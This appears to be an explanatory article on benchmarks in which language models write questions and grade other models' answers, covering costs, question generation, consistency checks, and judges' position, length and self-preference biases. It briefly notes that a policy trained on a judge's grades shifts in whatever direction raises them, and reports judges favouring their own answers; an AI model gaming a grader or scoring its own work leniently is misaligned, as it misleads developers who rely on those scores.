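# Unsupervised benchmarks in which one language model grades another

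## What an unsupervised benchmark is

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions and a procedure for scoring a model's answers. Developers use benchmarks to see whether a new model improves on the old one, and customers use them to choose between products. In most benchmarks, people write the questions and decide which answers are correct. An unsupervised benchmark uses language models for some or all of that work. Usually one model, the judge, grades the answers of another, the candidate.

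The word "unsupervised" comes from machine learning, where it describes learning from data without labels. A label here is a judgement of correctness or quality from a person or a trusted check, such as an answer key.

### From one question to a ranking

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked several chatbots to find $f(2)$, given that $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$. The correct value is $32 - 18 - 14 = 0$. A candidate writes some lines of working and ends with a number. If the benchmark has a reference answer (a correct answer, here 0), a short program can compare the candidate's number with it and record a 1 or a 0. Without one, the judge receives only the question and the candidate's answer, and it may be wrong about whether the answer is correct.

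*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives a notation for this setup. Given a prompt $x$, a model $m$ returns an output $m(x)$. Correct labels would give that output a true score $s(x, m(x))$, equal to 1 or 0. The judge gives it a proxy score $\tilde{s}(x, m(x))$, also 1 or 0. The benchmark ranks models by their average proxy score over many prompts. The same notation covers a contest between two chatbots, where a 1 means that the model's reply beat its rival's, and a safety test, where a 1 means that the reply was safe. Anyone who relies on the judge assumes that the averages of $\tilde{s}$ put the models in the same order as the averages of $s$ would.

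People normally write a benchmark's questions and reference answers. When a model grades the responses, people also check this judge by labelling a sample of responses themselves and calculating the agreement rate, which is the share of the judge's verdicts that match their labels.

### Why replace the people

The obvious reason to build a benchmark without human experts is cost. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that building GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, cost $566,296. The estimate assumes 30 tasks per occupation, five reviews per task and 109 minutes per review, or about 12,000 hours in total, paid at the going wages. It is rough and probably too low. The 109 minutes is the average time for reviewing a model's output, used because no better figure was available. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, drew on nearly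 1,000 specialists and a prize pool of $500,000, according to *EternalMath* (2026). Checking a model's grading can also be expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for labels from expert oncologists.

By contrast, *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports producing 1,854 tasks for $514.76. Gemini 3.1 Pro designed the tasks from textbook chapters, and Claude Opus 4.6 verified them. That is about 28 cents a task, compared with roughly $430 in the GDPval estimate. The exact ratio means little because the tasks are of different kinds and the smaller figure covers only computing, but the difference is large enough to show why the approach is attractive.

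Once a benchmark is on the web, its questions can end up in the training data of later models, and a high score may then reflect memorisation. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) give this as a reason to generate new questions for every run. They also consider users for whom no benchmark exists, such as a hospital that wants to know which model best summarises its clinical notes. There is no answer key for a good summary, and writing reference summaries by hand is slow.

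A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the leading models answer nearly every question correctly and their scores no longer separate them. Someone then has to find questions that current models fail but that still have definite answers. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that these questions increasingly have to come from experts at the forefront of their fields, and there are few such people. FrontierMath, a set of a few hundred research-level mathematics problems, reportedly took research mathematicians months to write.

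The candidate may eventually be better than the available experts. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked five people to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. They were right 60% of the time, while a language model was right about 80% of the time. An answer key based on their guesses would have marked many of the model's correct answers wrong. Using a model as the judge does not necessarily solve this problem, because a newly released candidate may well be better than the judge too, as Dorner and colleagues point out.

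### MT-Bench and the 85% figure

The practice took hold in 2023. Researchers tried GPT-4 as a grader within ten days of its release, and the developers of Vicuna, an open chatbot, soon used GPT-4's grades as their main evaluation. GPT-4 helped write 80 questions and then rated the chatbots' answers from one to ten. The blogger cameronrwolfe, who tells this history in *Using LLMs for Evaluation*, notes that the Vicuna evaluation drew a backlash at the time.

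Much the same group, Zheng and colleagues, then tested whether the grades could be trusted. For MT-Bench, they wrote 80 two-part questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Most had no reference answer. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 compared the same pairs. When both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

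The 85% figure became the standard argument for model judges, but it leaves out ties. With ties included, along with cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans. Random guessing would give 33%. The experiment supports the claim that GPT-4 matches a graduate student's preferences about as well as another graduate student does, though preference is a looser standard than correctness. The model judges also showed biases, such as favoring longer answers. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality, so a high average does not guarantee a correct ranking.

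### Three degrees of "unsupervised"

The first degree of "unsupervised" removes only the reference answers. In MT-Bench, for example, people still wrote the questions and checked the judge.

In the second degree, models also write the questions, and people only check the judge. Friedland, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PPLqa*, call their method unsupervised in roughly this sense. GPT-4 wrote 200 questions on four subjects, and a formula scored each answer without any model giving a verdict. The formula uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. It takes the difference between the perplexity of the question and answer together and that of the answer alone, and a small difference is supposed to mean a good answer. It took human rankings of the same answers to show that, across the four subjects, the plain version of the formula picked the human favourite of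 two answers 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

The third degree removes that check too. In Apartsin and Aperstein's CoEval, a pool of models takes turns writing questions with reference answers, answering the questions and judging the answers. The system can give more weight to judges whose scores agree more closely with the whole panel's, and to questions on which the candidates' scores vary more. The whole procedure can run without human labels.

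To test whether the method works, Apartsin and Aperstein used questions with known answers. The panel's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with objective correctness, and the weighted version ranked thirteen models in almost exactly their true order (a rank correlation of 0.95). These results are good, but such a test requires labels, so a hospital without them has to assume that the method would work as well on its own task.

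### The labels inside the judge

Even a benchmark of the third degree contains human judgement, because the judge has usually learnt from people. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further on example answers and on human preferences between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that training InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples, mainly human-written, and then comparisons between answers to 33,000 prompts. Wen and colleagues report that the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 were trained using nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million preference judgements.

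This affects how to interpret the 85%, because GPT-4 had learnt from human preferences before it was asked to predict them. Zheng and colleagues gave this training as a reason to expect such judges to do well.

Some evidence suggests that the old labels also limit the judge. Wen and colleagues trained the same Llama model on different sets of labels to decide which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. It reached 65.5% accuracy with labels from people and 65.2% with labels from GPT-4o. They suggest that GPT-4o may judge helpfulness no better than the human data behind it allows. One near-tie is weak evidence for that, but the model did better, at 68.0%, with a third set of labels, which came from a Llama model trained only to predict text. The method searched for labels that the model could predict from one another and that did not contradict each other. This is about as close to "no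 labels" as anyone has come, but people still wrote the task description and the rule for what counts as a contradiction.

Most unsupervised benchmarks can claim to use no new labels, but they still rely on the labels used to train the judge. This matters most for tasks unlike any the original labellers saw, because the judge's training gives the least reason to trust it on those tasks.

### Using grades to train a model

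Developers can use grades to rank finished models, and also to train a model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. It reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The rule for choosing an action from the temperature is called the policy, and training changes the policy so that it collects more reward. When developers train a language model this way, the model is the policy. It receives a prompt, writes a whole answer, and receives one number as the reward for it.

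A reward of 1 is hard to interpret alone, since the question may have been easy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), deals with this by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt and comparing them. If the $G$ answers in the group earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

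Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. Suppose 4 of them are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +3.87. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question, even if many of the answers were wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out.

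Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without the details of any one algorithm, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $y$ is the policy's answer to prompt $x$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. DeepSeek set $\beta$ at only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so its anchor moved along behind the policy. Some teams drop the penalty altogether. In a test on visual mathematics problems, *APO* (2025) found that the model without it learnt faster at first but later got worse, and also lost more of its general ability.

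These formulas don't specify where the reward comes from. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, it came mainly from comparing final answers with known ones and from running code against tests. The model saw no human-written reasoning during this training, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Other researchers have tried to do without known answers. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes rewards based on a model's own confidence, or on whether an answer matches the one that most of the model's samples give. It also has the model write the questions.

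This raises the questions of when a model's grades track the quality that correct labels would measure, and whether a grader that works for a benchmark would also make labels unnecessary for training. A grader could work for a benchmark and still fail in training, because the candidate stays fixed during benchmarking, whereas a policy in training changes in whatever direction raises its grades.

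## Getting test questions without writing them by hand

A good benchmark question has a definite answer, separates stronger models from weaker ones, and resembles the work someone wants a model to do. Experts who write questions by hand can aim for all three. Cheaper methods, which either have models write the questions or collect questions that people asked for their own reasons, usually give up at least one.

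### Writing questions from a description

The most direct method is to describe a task to a model and ask for questions. In CoEval, Apartsin and Aperstein start from a one-sentence description, such as assessing how drugs interact in a given patient. They first ask the model how such cases vary. For drug interactions, it listed four levels of severity, two mechanisms and four kinds of patient, which makes 32 combinations. They then ask for features that change only the wording, and for a scoring rubric. Finally, the model receives one combination, such as a moderate interaction in a pregnant patient, and writes a realistic question with an expected answer. With $N$ questions and $|S|$ combinations, each combination gets at least $\lfloor N/|S| \rfloor$ questions, so the 40 questions on drug interactions covered every combination at least once.

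No step checks whether a question makes sense or whether its expected answer is right. Difficulty can be one of the features that vary. For clinical reasoning, CoEval asked for routine, intermediate and hard questions. It then gives more weight to the questions that best separate the candidates. On 71% of 120 generated questions in three fields, the best of three candidates scored at least 0.15 higher than the worst on a scale from 0 to 1.

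Apartsin and Aperstein used public science questions when they found that CoEval's ranking of thirteen models closely matched the true one. They had no true ranking for the generated questions, so the match is not evidence that those questions are good.

They make a better case for using new questions of some kind. They trained a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions, and it then scored 100% on them, while GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 questions that the small model had not memorised, it scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%.

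*Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (Bai, Ying and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to have the judge write the questions. When GPT-4 graded another model's answers to Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, 18 of 100 verdicts were wrong. Bai and colleagues attributed the errors to gaps in GPT-4's knowledge and reasoned that a judge that wrote its own questions could keep to subjects it understood. They therefore had GPT-4 write ten questions on each of 1,000 topics, plus follow-up questions for models that had answered correctly. Human experts checked GPT-4's own answers to 100 of the questions and found no mistakes.

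The questions were easy for other chatbots too. ChatGPT received full marks on 99.3% of them, and the much smaller Vicuna-13B on 96.5%. GPT-4 graded the answers, so leniency may explain some of these scores, but either way the test left little room to rank models better than Vicuna.

### Letting the candidates set the questions

For some tasks a computer can work out the answer, so the question writer doesn't need to know it. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) describes a game in which models write short Python programs and challenge one another to predict the output. Running the program gives the correct answer, so the game needs no judge.

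The game lasts 50 rounds. In each round, every model has three attempts to produce nine distinct wrong answers and a program that runs without error. The program must also differ enough from the model's earlier ones. Gould and colleagues convert each program into a vector and require a cosine distance of more than 0.336, a threshold they chose by looking at which questions it grouped together. They prompt each model to write the hardest question it can still answer at least 55% of the time, but they set no fixed filter for difficulty.

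All the players then answer all the questions as multiple choice, with the right answer and three of the nine wrong ones. Models' answers depend a good deal on which options appear and in what order, so the game repeats each question with reshuffled options until the standard error of a player's score falls below 0.05. TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games, turns the results into a ranking.

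The ranking of six models had a correlation of 0.92 with MMLU-Pro and 0.90 with GPQA Diamond, two established tests with answer keys. These comparisons involve few models. Only five had GPQA scores, so 0.90 means that one pair of neighbours swapped places. The correlation was 0.58 with Humanity's Last Exam, on which all the models scored below 6%, and 0.30 with a benchmark listed as BigBench Hard. The citation for BigBench Hard leads to BigCodeBench, a programming test, so the name may be a mistake. If it is, it's odd that the ranking correlated least with a programming test, because the game is made of programming puzzles.

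More importantly, weaker models can write questions that distinguish between stronger ones. Gould and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 questions written by four weaker models. The questions separated the two, and the ranking hardly changed when both also contributed questions. This works because Python supplies the answers, but that also limits the method, because a model with access to a Python interpreter can solve every question trivially.

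In *UPME*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025) have models write questions about images, where no program can supply the answer. They pick a reviewer and two candidates at random, show the reviewer an image, and ask it for one question directly related to the image's content. They don't filter the questions for validity or difficulty. The reviewer then compares the candidates' answers, and the final ranking gives more weight to reviewers that score well themselves.

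With six models and 25 images, this method produced a rank correlation of 0.972 with MMStar, a benchmark with human-written questions, and 0.886 with ScienceQA. These correlations are impressive, but the images came from those same two benchmarks, and MMStar's creators had carefully selected theirs so that answering requires looking at the picture. The method therefore benefited from human work and might not do as well with randomly chosen photographs.

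### Using questions that people really asked

Benchmarks can take questions from users of search engines and chatbots. Natural Questions does this, as do WildBench, which samples prompts from public chatbot logs, and Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter their own prompts and vote on the replies. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *UQ* that such questions are realistic but tend to be easy, because people often ask about the same things. Several of these benchmarks are close to saturation. People can also manipulate the results of benchmarks that let anyone submit prompts and vote.

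Nie and colleagues looked instead for real questions that nobody had answered. They began with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Rule-based filters kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had no answers at all, and had enough views and votes for their site. GPT-4o then tried to answer each one, and a second model, o4-mini, assessed the question and the attempt together. A question was kept if o4-mini rated it well defined, solvable in principle and objective in each of three runs. o4-mini also had to estimate at most a 40% chance that GPT-4o's answer was correct and at most a 70% chance that experts could solve the question. Human reviewers cut the remaining 7,685 questions to 500.

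By o4-mini's estimates, the model filter lowered the average chance that experts could solve a question from 78% to 32%. This is hardly independent evidence of difficulty, because o4-mini also did the filtering. The candidates' results are more convincing, because even the best candidate, o3-pro, produced an answer that passed the automatic checks on only 15% of the questions.

Those checks are the weak point. Nie and colleagues tested them on Humanity's Last Exam, which has an answer key. Even with the most precise version, only 40% of the accepted answers were correct, and it accepted only a quarter of all correct answers. The checks also ranked models unreliably. Across six versions of differing strength, each of four models came first at least once, and only the strongest version reproduced the true order.

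At least one model passed the checks on 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. People examined answers to 91 of these and found 10 correct. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist. The true share may be somewhat higher than 10 in 91, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. Stanford's *About Unsolved Questions*, the project's leaderboard, still listed 10 solved questions in June 2026. GPT-5 had passed the automatic checks on 88 questions, more than any other model, but had no verified solutions, quite possibly because nobody had examined its answers. The leaderboard had no models from 2026, so it is a poor guide to what AI can now solve, but it does show that questions nobody had to write for the test can take a lot of work to grade.

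### Checking answers without a key

Some questions can be checked without an answer key. The simplest check is to ask the same question in different words. If the question has one right answer and the candidate gives two different answers, at least one of them is wrong.

Jain, Saifullah and colleagues (2023), in *Bring Your Own Data! Self-Supervised Evaluation of Large Language Models*, do the reverse: they change the meaning and measure whether the model reacts. They take a factual sentence $x_i$ from Wikipedia and insert "not" after the first "is", "was" or "were" to make a false sentence $x_i'$. A model that knows the fact should find the false version more surprising, which means a higher perplexity. The score is the average increase,

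$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log \operatorname{ppl}(x_i') - \log \operatorname{ppl}(x_i)\right].$$

Over 1,000 sentences, this score closely tracked accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, especially for models without instruction training. The test needs no answer key, but it needs a text whose sentences are mostly true. Jain and colleagues note that the test would be much less meaningful on fan fiction.

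In a round trip, a model translates something and then translates it back. For example, it might describe a program in words, then write a new program from that description alone. Running both programs on the same inputs shows whether they behave the same way. Nie and colleagues use a version for ordinary answers, in which a model reads an answer, guesses the question, and compares its guess with the real one. This catches answers that don't address the question, but adds little otherwise. With o3 as the checker, combining this test with a check for factual and logical errors raised the share of accepted answers that were correct from 22% to 24%.

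A third kind of check uses several questions whose answers constrain one another. For example, if $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$, then $f(2) = 0$. The remainder when $f(x)$ is divided by $x - 2$ must equal $f(2)$, and 2 is a root exactly when $f(2)$ is zero. A candidate that gives 0 for $f(2)$ and 4 for the remainder has made a mistake.

However, a candidate that misreads the 14 as 10 will say that $f(2) = 4$, that the remainder is 4, and that 2 is not a root. These answers agree with each other, but they are all wrong. Round trips have the same problem. Python's `round` function turns 2.5 into 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. A model might describe `round(x)` as rounding halves up and then write `round(x)` again from that description, so the programs would match even though the description is false.

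More generally, if correct answers always pass a check, the pass rate is

$$p = a + w,$$

where $a$ is the share of question sets answered correctly and $w$ the share answered wrongly but consistently. The pass rate is therefore an upper limit on accuracy. It ranks candidates correctly only if $w$ doesn't differ too much between them. A candidate with $a = 0.6$ and $w = 0.1$ would lose to one with $a = 0.5$ and $w = 0.3$.

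Real models differ in this way. Jain and colleagues asked what type of creature a sterlet is, and then what type it is not. A model from the company Cohere answered "Fish" both times. It was consistent, but it had ignored the "not", a weakness that its good TriviaQA score had hidden. OpenAI's small text-ada-001 nearly always changed its answer when the question changed, as it should, and so did well on the negation test despite a low TriviaQA score. It thought that a sterlet had a spiny body and a long, sharp tongue. (It is a kind of sturgeon.)

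One response is to stop trying to measure correctness. *ReasonerRank* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by whether their reasoning is consistent and follows instructions, and reports better results than majority voting or peer review. This may suit someone who wants clear explanations, but a wrong answer can still score well if its reasoning is fluent and orderly.

### Objections to generated questions

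A model may write questions that it is better at answering than other models are. In SKATE, Gould and colleagues looked at the questions that each model had written and could itself answer more than 55% of the time. Five models had such questions, and four of them did best on their own. The effect is probably smaller than it looks, since selecting questions that the writer answered well raises the writer's score. The prompt had also told the models to write questions that their rivals would fail. Leaving a model's own questions out of its score would remove the direct advantage, but the model might still benefit from questions written by closely related models, and four of the six models in SKATE were versions of Claude.

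In UPME, Zhang and colleagues defend the preference by arguing that a reviewer can judge answers better when it understands its own question. Claude 3 Haiku misjudged two answers about where a seated person was in a baseball photograph, but agreed with the human verdict after asking its own question about the player's position. Overall, the reviewers' accuracy on MMStar images rose from 64% to 88%, but the comparison also changed the scoring method, so the questions may not account for the whole gain. Even if they do, the examination by GPT-4 shows that a judge that asks only about what it knows may write a test that is too easy. SKATE avoids this trade-off, but only for tasks that a machine can check.

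Invalid questions are harder to dismiss. Bai and colleagues checked 100 answers and found no errors, but the error rate could still be about 3%, or 300 bad answers in the full set of 10,000. CoEval's weighting may make the problem worse, because an ambiguous question, or one with a wrong expected answer, can split the candidates and so receive more weight than a sound question that they all answer correctly. A second model can review the questions, as Claude Opus 4.6 did for the textbook tasks in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation*, but it may miss the same errors as the first. For now, the only convincing filters are running the question as a program and having people read it.

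Generated questions may not represent real use. GPT-4 classified 35% of its own questions as requiring analysis, compared with 3% of the Google searches in Natural Questions. CoEval deliberately spreads its questions evenly over kinds of case that may be common or very rare in a real clinic. This ensures that rare cases appear, but the average score then describes an invented mix of patients. A user who knows how often each kind of case occurs could reweight the scores.

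The choice of questions can change which model ranks first. When Apartsin and Aperstein generated tests in four fields for six models, three different models came first, and the rankings agreed only weakly (an average Kendall correlation of 0.19, where 1 means the same order). Each field had 25 questions, so part of the disagreement is noise. In code explanation, the top model came first in only 60% of resamples. But the top model in legal analysis came first in practically all of them, and a different model came first in mathematics. A law firm may therefore find a modest set of its own past questions more useful than a large generated benchmark in another field.

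## How a model grades an answer, and how the grader is tested

After the candidates answer the questions, the judge scores each answer. Details unrelated to quality, such as which of two answers comes first in the prompt, can change the score. A designer can detect some of these errors without labels.

### The grading call

A program sends the judge a prompt with instructions, the question, one or more answers and sometimes a reference answer. The judge replies in text, and a parser extracts the verdict.

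*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three grading formats. In direct assessment, the judge reads one answer and gives it a score, such as 7 out of 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In rubric-based evaluation, the judge checks the answer against yes-or-no criteria, such as "gives the correct value of $f(2)$", and the score depends on how many the answer meets.

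Comparing two answers is often easier than scoring one. *SoK* (2026) describes a study of legal answers in which a GPT-5.4 grader matched attorneys' orderings better when it chose between pairs of answers than when it used a rubric. But the grader may need to be fairly capable for comparison to work better. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested graders on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time when it compared the answers and 88.0% when it scored them separately, but smaller models often did better when they scored the answers separately.

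The simplest parser reads only the score that the judge wrote, which discards information. Before writing a score, a language model assigns a probability to each possible one. Suppose it gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 4. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.8 and 5.8. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues that this loss of information is one reason why a judge's separate scores can contradict its pairwise choices. Wang and colleagues found that the average did better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Asking for an explanation first often made the average less useful, because the judge then put nearly all the probability on one score. Many providers don't reveal these probabilities, so designers often have only the written score.

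Parsing can also fail. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) required verdicts in a strict format, but Devstral Small 2 broke the rules in 211 of 612 replies by adding formatting marks. Usami and colleagues therefore treat the model, prompt, rubric, parser and serving software together as the judge. If any of these changes, they consider the result a new judge that needs new tests.

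### Swapping two answers

Suppose a hospital's judge compares two summaries of a clinical note, X and Y, and X is slightly better. Let $q$ be the judge's preference for X based on content, and $b$ the bonus it gives to whichever summary comes first. Both are in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing X. If $q = 0.4$ and $b = 0.8$, then:

- With X first, the log-odds are $q + b = 1.2$, so $p$ is 77% and the judge picks X.
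- With Y first, the log-odds are $q - b = -0.4$, so $p$ is 40% and the judge picks Y.

The judge picks the first summary both times, so swapping the two summaries changes the winner. This happens whenever the bonus for coming first is larger than the judge's preference based on content, so it is most likely when the answers are closely matched.

The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of runs. Pombal and colleagues count contradictory verdicts as a tie. Wang and colleagues average the probabilities, which in this example gives X a 58% chance, preserving the slight preference for it.

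Judges still often change their pick when the order of the two answers is swapped. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges each compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, with no ties allowed. The winner changed in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Choosing at random would change the winner in 50% of pairs.

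A judge can flip even when it knows enough to choose correctly. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked judges to choose between a sound machine-learning study design and a version with a planted flaw. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 picked the sound design in one order and the flawed design in the other. Another model read Opus's explanations for the correct choices in these cases and judged that 92% identified the flaw.

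A flip rate counts random changes as well as a systematic preference for one position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, isolate the systematic part by showing each pair in both orders and calculating

$$|P(\text{first answer wins}) - 0.5|,$$

which is 0 for a judge with no overall preference and 0.5 for one that always picks the same position. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004 and GPT-5.4 at 0.083.

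A low value on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model strongly preferred the second answer when comparing summaries. In 794 of its 908 order-dependent results, Haiku chose the second summary both times, and in only one did it choose the first both times. Rubrics don't entirely remove the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that judges favour score options at certain places in the rubric's list. Shuffling the options reduced the bias, but it improved agreement with people mainly for the most biased judges.

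### Longer answers

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that model judges favoured longer answers, but newer results conflict. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict for all 21 of their judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues asked judges to rank eight answers to each of 620 medical questions, and doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. Neither result separates the effect of length from that of quality. A longer medical answer may well be more complete, and completeness was one of the grading criteria.

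Adding text that doesn't improve an answer is a more informative test of length bias than correlating scores with length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) expanded answers mostly with filler. Three judges favoured the expanded versions, while Claude slightly favoured the originals. All four nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, so they were not ignoring content. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that obvious filler counted against an answer, while an authoritative-sounding clause with no content could count in its favour. The main risk now seems to be that judges reward text that only looks substantial, which a correlation with length can easily miss.

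### A model's preference for its own answers

A judge may rank its own model's answers first because they are the best. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the eight judges together also ranked Opus first by a wide margin. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that you can't tell from a win rate whether a model is biased toward its own answers or gives better ones.

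Ansari and colleagues therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answers. Eight models answered all the questions and ranked all the answers without seeing which model had written them. They measured self-preference as the average rank that the other seven judges gave an answer, minus the rank that its own model gave it. If the others put an answer in fifth place on average and its own model puts it third, the result is +2. Self-preference averaged +1.22 places and was positive for every judge.

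| Judge | Places gained from its own judging | Rivals ranked below its own answer | Own score minus other judges' score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | 56.8% | +0.55 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

Scores and ranks can disagree about whether a model favors itself. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but it marked down its rivals' answers even more and so ranked itself higher. The figure for Opus is also hard to compare with the rest, because the other judges already gave its answers an average rank of about 2.0, which left room to gain only about one place.

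Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. The judges may be responding to a familiar style or to familiar ideas about what makes a good answer.

However, the other judges can agree and still be wrong. If GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own answers higher because of a real strength that the other judges' scores did not reflect, this method would count the difference as bias. Ansari and colleagues had not finished the review by physicians that might settle whose scores were right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgements, but those also come from other models.

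A better way to test for self-preference is to use questions with checkable answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) call self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is better and harmful when it is worse. They found that much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate. But when stronger models answered wrongly, they were more likely than weaker ones to favour their own answers.

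Pombal and colleagues measured the harmful kind of bias with criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. For GPT-5 judging code, the ratio was about 20, but it compares rare errors, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. On a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The bias was worse in pairwise comparison than in the other formats.

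A judge that wrongly votes for its own answer may do so only because the question was hard. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of beating a better one and other models' wrong answers about 43%, which leaves 19 points of self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control explained 89.6% of the apparent bias. The share may be different for current judges, because the models tested were mostly older and the larger ones tended to show more bias after the control.

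A judge that is equally lenient towards every model's wrong answers makes the scores less precise but favours no model. Self-preference that remains after accounting for this leniency can move a model up the ranking. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, Pombal and colleagues found that it shifted scores by up to 10 points, though their reference there was a vote among five models. I would be wary of any close ranking in which the judge, or a model from its family, is also a candidate.

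### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict under equivalent conditions, and valid if its verdicts are right. A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts are useless because they don't depend on which answer is better.

A designer can measure a judge's reliability without labels, by comparing the judge's verdicts with each other, but needs labels to measure its validity. Suppose a judge passes 70 of 100 answers and gives the same verdicts every time. The record would look the same whether all 70 answers deserved to pass or 20 of them were wrong.

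Contradictions do set an upper limit on validity. If a judge has to pick a winner and its choice flips on a share $f$ of pairs, at least one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs is wrong. Its accuracy, averaged over both orders, is therefore at most

$$1 - \frac{f}{2}.$$

For DeepSeek-V3.1, with $f = 0.53$, the limit is 73.5% on those summaries. Its real accuracy could be much lower.

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers for repeatability and position bias, collecting about 541,000 judgements across three benchmarks. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but also the strongest position bias, choosing one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. High repeatability alone can therefore make a badly biased judge look trustworthy.

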